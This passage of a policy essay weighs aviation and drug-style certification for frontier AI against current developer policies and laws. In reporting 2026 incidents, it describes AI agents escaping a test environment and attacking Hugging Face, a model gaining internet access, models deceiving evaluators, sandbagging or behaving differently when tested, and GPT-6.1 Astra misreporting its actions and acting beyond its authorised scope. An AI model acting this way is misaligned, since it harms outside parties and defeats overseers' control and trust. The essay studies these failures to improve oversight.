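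A developer could still submit one version and release another, or use the model inside the company as soon as training ends. Salvador considers this one of the hardest problems. Volkswagen deceived regulators in a similar way by fitting 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An employee eventually told regulators about the devices, which is one reason Salvador wants to protect and reward whistleblowers.

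### Testing the aviation analogy

**Complete requirements.** The FAA starts from thousands of published requirements and adds special conditions, 32 of them for the Airbus A380. No comparable list exists for frontier AI. Regulators could list the ways a model might cause harm and write a requirement for each, but they would have to anticipate harms that have never happened, and they might miss dangers that arise only when several failures coincide. The FAA has the same difficulty, as the 737 MAX showed, but an aircraft has far fewer functions to consider.

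**Tests that reveal worst-case behaviour.** Test pilots can fly an aircraft at its limits because they know that speed, weight and altitude matter, but nobody knows which wording will bring out a language model's worst behaviour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. People also deliberately search for such weaknesses. A model that fails on only one random request in a million is not very safe if someone publishes a request that makes it fail.

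A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Researchers have built models that perform poorly unless the user supplies a password, and have observed other models deceiving their evaluators in experiments. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that researchers at the institute, an independent British research body, concluded that safety evaluations are useful but cannot establish safety alone.

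**A stable product.** AI has an advantage here because every copy of a model's file can be identical, while no two aircraft are. But developers often retrain a model after release, and even an unchanged model can become more capable when people find better ways to use it, to a degree that an aircraft can't. Salvador gives the example of prompting models to reason step by step, which immediately improved the results of existing ones.

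An airliner operates in a bounded setting, because trained pilots fly it within published limits. A deployment card can restrict who uses an AI model, but members of the public can ask a chatbot almost anything. If the developer publishes the model's weights, others can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the FAIA cannot recall it.

The FAA has learned what to look for from decades of accident investigations, and in some fields it can set numerical limits. For a commercial space launch, the expected number of casualties from the main hazards must not exceed 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the harm from a frontier model. Salvador suggests reducing risks as far as reasonably practicable and running large numbers of simulated tests. Incident reports would also build up a record of failures, but too late for the first models.

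These differences matter less at the gate before training. Much of what the FAIA checks there, such as who can enter the data centre and copy the file, is ordinary security work. Determining whether a model is safe for millions of people to use is much harder.

### The FDA analogy

Other proposals take the FDA as their starting point, partly because people have lost confidence in voluntary promises. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* says that AI companies have already broken theirs.

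In their 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?", which Salvador often quotes, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that a company will test its product more thoroughly if the regulator demands more evidence than the company would have gathered for itself. A drug company also has a reason to be honest because it will need approval for its next drug. Salvador thinks this incentive is at least as strong in AI, where a developer that falls out with the regulator could quickly lose its place at the frontier.

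Carpenter and Ezell also identify several difficulties. The regulator has to write its criteria before it understands the risks, and it may assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones. Companies may give it unreliable results. The FDA's statistical methods rely on large samples and well-defined risks, neither of which is available yet for AI. There may also be too many developers to supervise. Salvador's main reply to the last point is that very few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

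The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on 20 expert interviews and a literature review. It compares foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It mainly recommends a gate before a foundation model goes on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. It would add a second gate for products that use the model in high-risk areas. Developers would also have to notify the regulator of large training runs and submit to outside audits. Unlike Salvador, the institute does not propose that developers need permission to train.

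The strongest reply is *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that convened experts on the FDA and AI. It argues that approval works best for a finished application whose safety and benefits can be measured. A hospital can check whether a program finds collapsed lungs, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model. For such models, AI Now suggests learning from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, and at least requiring clear documentation.

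The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the FDA's methods suit products with narrow uses, and says that regulators may need new ways to explore a general model's risks and more monitoring after release. Salvador objects to leaving all checks to the application stage, because someone can steal a model, or its developer can use it internally, before any application exists. The two positions are compatible if the first gate covers theft and the most dangerous abilities, and later gates cover particular uses.

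AI Now also points out that the FDA evaluates whether a drug works, while debates about AI focus on harm. Salvador's process doesn't assess benefits either, and a regulator that measures only risk can't tell whether a model's benefits justify the risk. Benefits are easier to measure for a particular use, which is another argument for a gate at the application stage.

### Statistical certification

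Levy and Perl make a narrower complaint, that laws require AI systems to have an acceptable level of risk without specifying that level. In their proposal, an authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Technicians then use statistical tools to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without needing to see inside it. Their example is an automatic braking system.

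The tools start with one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and make many small random changes to it. After each change, they record the network's confidence in the leading wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, the technicians can estimate the chance of a failure too rare to appear in the sample. They repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl calculate that margin with a standard inequality, which at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 images for a margin of one percentage point and about 1.5 million for a tenth of a point.

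For small networks of 300 artificial neurons used in aircraft collision avoidance, the estimates came within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. If the 1% means one percentage point, though, the tools are too imprecise to confirm a limit of one failure in 1,000. The bell curve also does not always fit. Levy and Perl give the example of language models tested with random typing errors.

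The tools also do not cover deliberate attacks, which are a major concern with a publicly available model. They could help the FAIA check a single requirement, such as whether a model still refuses a dangerous request with a spelling mistake in it, but not whether the list of requirements is complete. Levy and Perl praise DO-178 because, they say, no failure of software certified under it has caused an airliner to crash. But MCAS did broadly what Boeing had designed it to do, so a low failure rate would not have corrected the design.

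### Premises that have aged

Salvador took the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He believed no model had reached it, and put the largest at around 10²⁵. At the growth rate he cited, more than fourfold a year, the largest models would pass the threshold in less than two years.

The threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing. According to a study Salvador cites, the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If that has continued since August 2024, a developer could now match a 10²⁶ model of that time with about 10²⁵ operations and never enter the process, a problem Salvador foresaw. Lowering the threshold would catch such models, but would bring in more companies as computing gets cheaper. He cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities implied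 by the threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028.

As Levy and Perl note, the federal government revoked the executive order in 2025 and moved its policy towards competitiveness. The order had also required companies to report the location and power of large computing clusters. Salvador relied partly on those reports when he judged that secret training would be easy to detect, so a new law would have to restore the requirement.

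Salvador also assumed that each developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years, and he expected the FAIA to handle no more than a few projects a year. But developers may release improved versions between generations. If five developers each submitted a new version every three months, the FAIA would receive 20 applications a year. The FAIA could treat some releases as changes to a certified model, but it would then need a rule for deciding which changes are minor.

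### Cost, competition and expertise

Frequent releases would strengthen the objection that approval takes too long. If a review took three months and a better model appeared every two, many models would be out of date before they reached the public. Salvador expects reviews to become faster with experience, and points out that the FDA's median time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would be very long for AI. The FAIA would save more time by checking results as they arrive, as Salvador proposes, and by having standard tests ready before the model is finished.

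Delay matters less among American developers if they all face the same review. Foreign developers, however, would not need permission to train or release a model at home, which Salvador considers one of the most serious objections. A lead in AI has military as well as commercial value, so a slow process could harm the national security it is meant to protect. But a developer gains little by training a model quickly if a foreign government then steals it. The gate before training could therefore help preserve a lead, if the security it requires works. Salvador cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that even large investments in security might not stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

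Approval may also favour established companies. A certification that costs $20 million would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but multiply the cost of a $1 million model by 21. Carpenter's earlier research suggests that regulators also tend to approve products from experienced companies faster and on less evidence. Salvador thinks subsidies and extra help for new companies would easily solve the problem, because the process would cover only the largest projects. That argument weakens as smaller companies reach the threshold. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for companies with few users, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's if someone steals it.

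Salvador is less sure whether the FAIA could hire enough experts. About 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9% of all doctorate holders, and the FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, pilots and other specialists. He suggests bringing in academics for particular projects and getting automated tests from trusted developers. Using developers' tests would reduce the number of staff needed, but the FAIA would still need people who knew enough to tell when a test missed something important, knowledge the FAA lacked about MCAS.

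The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an AI regulator to have at least as much money as the aviation and nuclear power regulators, and notes that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has more than 1,000 staff. AI companies could pay part of the cost through fees, as drug companies do. But the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them influence over it. Congress could reduce that influence by setting the fees itself and keeping them the same whether the FAIA approves or refuses a model.

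## The gates AI developers and governments use now

No American or European authority has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. The developer decides, usually under a safety policy that it wrote. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Some laws now require developers to publish and follow a policy, but let them decide most of its contents.

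### How a developer's gate works

Most of these policies use a format that the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains in detail. The developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it.

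The developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. It then evaluates each new model and adds safeguards if the model reaches the threshold. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and if they are, the developer releases the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made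 up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published goals for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about its models' dangers.

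The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. That may be true, but the change makes Anthropic's standard depend on what its competitors do. In aircraft certification, Boeing must meet the same minimum climb gradient whether or not Airbus is about to deliver a new aeroplane.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" and earlier alert thresholds meant to give the company time to prepare. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to the policy as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025). As at OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who approve the plan work for the company that wants to release the model.

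### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Without being told to, the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The harm in this incident came during testing, before any release gate. OpenAI said later that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented it. But the company's framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools.

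Aviation authorities treat testing as dangerous in itself, so they require an experimental certificate for a prototype. The training authorisation Salvador proposes would play a similar role for AI, but no developer is currently required to have one.

Tests before release had already missed problems in another model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access. Because the model's first users were employees, it had reached them without passing the release gate.

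### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the Critical threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical for cyberattacks, and pauses internal work on it that does not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
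| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and says its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 20 September | Another model gains limited internet access during training |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's August warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reports that the company paused some work on Astra before it was sure the model had reached the Critical threshold. This was sensible, since waiting for proof would have meant developing a possibly Critical model under weaker protections. OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new security requirements, and moved safety research into the more secure environments first.

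OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needed about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. If monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded from automated tests and expert assessments that Astra had reached this level.

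As well as strengthening the safeguards, OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but give its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. An aviation authority similarly approves an aircraft only within stated operating limits, but OpenAI set the limits for its own product.

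OpenAI published some of its evidence that the safeguards worked. In tests designed to trick the models into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make five independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 36%. OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and monitors accounts it considers risky.

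OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but even 100 tests without an attempt would show only that the true rate was below about 3%. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

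OpenAI published its definition of Critical before Astra existed, so it fixed that criterion in advance. Its standard for adequate safeguards was much vaguer. The framework does not specify whether a refusal rate of 85% would have been too low, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard a year earlier.

In *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, critics argued that developers should publish their criteria before deciding whether a model meets them. They also warned that safeguards that hold for a few months may fail against a much more capable model. OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough 25 days after its first warning.

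### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the company said it would not, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest about which actions it had taken. The report also said that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

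OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it in later releases, so the decision was closer to a hold than a final rejection. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company also said the decision was separate from the 20 September incident, after which it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) presented the shelving as OpenAI declining to sell a product that its own safety team would not clear. The decision is evidence that an internal gate can stop a release, even a day before the company's annual developers' conference. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI gave up less by skipping one version than it would have by shelving its only flagship. Holding back a model will be harder when a competitor has just released something better.

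The failure also shows why a developer has to evaluate each version afresh. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended, and had highlighted its tendency to stay within its authorised scope. The next version was worse at staying within scope, and as with other retrained networks, only new tests could reveal the decline, however small the change in version number.

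### Safety cases for AI training

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for a gate earlier in development. Under these guidelines, developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's goal is for these documents to be full safety cases, though it accepts that safety cases will be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

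*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers should be able to explain, in a safety case, why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares such proposals with practice in industries that have used safety cases for years. A safety case needs a stated setting, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks. A training run has one, because the developer knows which computers it uses, who has access to them, and whether they connect to the internet. A convincing safety case may therefore be easier to write for training than for release.

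Under OpenAI's guidelines, the documents would explain how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it would detect a problem. The developer should record staff objections, keep logs that nobody can alter, and test its containment by having models try to escape under controlled conditions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. If nobody responds to a serious alert within the time limit, training should stop automatically.

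Giving each of the three reviewers a veto helps if one notices something the others missed, but it helps less if they all read the same safety case and work towards the same release date. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that it does not rest with one level of management. He also wants developers to treat an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Aviation investigators learn from near misses in the same way. A developer that counts only successful escapes would learn nothing until harm had occurred.

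The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI described a process that covers a model's whole life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that life into research, internal use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

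This is the closest OpenAI has come to the phases and gates of type certification, and it puts a gate in front of the employees who encountered the failures in July. But OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so it is unclear how many the group will see.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a formal gate for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does this assessment itself. AI in products such as medical devices generally follows the existing procedure for the product, which often includes a check by an outside body. Aircraft fall largely under separate aviation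 rules.

A provider has to repeat the assessment if it changes the system substantially. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

No provider has had to pass this gate yet. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

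General-purpose models come under other parts of the Act, which have applied since August 2025. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not need the Commission's approval before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, order the developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

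California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law enforces a company's commitments without setting a minimum standard for them. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits of frontier developers, which can show whether a company followed its own policy, even if that policy is weak.

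OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the European and Californian laws. It covers released models, but it covers models used internally only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. According to OpenAI (2026), some of its internal practices under the *Preparedness Framework* go beyond current legal requirements. After the Hugging Face incident, those practices look at least as important as the ones the law covers.

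The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. RedState describes the federal review as a process to which companies can choose to submit their models. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says the government approved GPT-5.6 before its release, but under a voluntary process that approval would not be a licence.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but is not enforceable in court. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing. These leave the decision to start or resume a run to the company, and recommend that it go ahead only if its senior leaders are satisfied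 with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Process | Criteria fixed beforehand | Decision-maker | Independent evidence | Legal force | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certification | Yes, in the certification basis | The FAA | FAA inspections and flight tests, though designees make many findings | Binding | The FAA can revoke the certificate or ground the fleet |
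| Developers' own policies | Capability thresholds, but rarely a measurable standard for safeguards | The developer | Outside testers, on terms the developer accepts | None unless a law adds it | The developer |
| EU high-risk systems | Yes, in general terms | Usually the provider, with an outside body for some products | Varies with the product | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities |
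| EU general-purpose models | Duties, but no numerical limit on risk | The developer | The Commission can evaluate the model | Binding | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's published framework | The developer | No required audit, though Illinois SB 315 adds audits | Binding, with fines | None in the law itself |
| White House accord | General commitments | The developer | An outside auditor | None | None |

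A court might also stop a developer. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards, as thezvi reported. The judge would have to decide without a certification basis or a test plan, and it is uncertain whether the claim has legal merit.

### The case for flexibility

Developers can change their tests quickly. In 2026, OpenAI replaced a test of cyberattack skills after Astra scored 100% on it, because a test with a perfect score can't distinguish one model from a more dangerous successor. OpenAI also suspected that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built the new test from 20 more recent flaws. A regulator that had written the old test into law might have needed a public consultation to replace it.

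In a related argument for voluntary commitments, the Carnegie Endowment says companies can try them out before governments turn them into rules. Companies can also adopt them without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. This has partly happened. California now enforces the kind of framework that developers first wrote voluntarily, and OpenAI revised its approach to training within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. A law drafted in 2024 might well have regulated release and ignored training, as OpenAI's framework largely did.

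### The case against self-approval

A developer that approves its own model has a financial interest in the outcome. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The employees spoke anonymously. OpenAI said it takes security concerns seriously but needs to move faster.

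The people who check the models also depend on the company for their careers, as Boeing's delegates do. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also leads research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The company's chief research officer said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. It probably will, but it also means the head of safety reports to someone responsible for producing the models.

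In October OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. By contrast, federal law forbids Boeing to interfere with its delegates' work.

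OpenAI has since let in outside assessors, signing agreements in November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

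These terms are better than a company usually gives its critics, but they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

New rules may not be enough if a company's staff are always rushing. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to have the layers of protection against human error that nuclear plants and airports have. But those industries developed their cultures under regulators who could shut them down, so it is hard to separate the cultures from the regulators' authority.

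The argument for flexibility is mostly about letting developers design the tests, which is compatible with the objection to letting them judge their own results. In aviation, the applicant proposes the means of compliance, and the FAA has the final say on both the method and the results. A similar division in AI would let developers replace outdated tests quickly without also deciding whether their models passed.

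Stage-gated certification of AI would need common standards of evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has called for international standards and plans to set up a standards body with Google and Anthropic by early 2027. Certification would also need assessors who are independent of the developers. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government body might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The institute was reviewing a framework proposed by one developer, and found liability for severe harm the hardest part to define. Liability would create consequences for breaching the other obligations, but the framework states it only as a single principle, which someone still has to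 turn into a workable standard.
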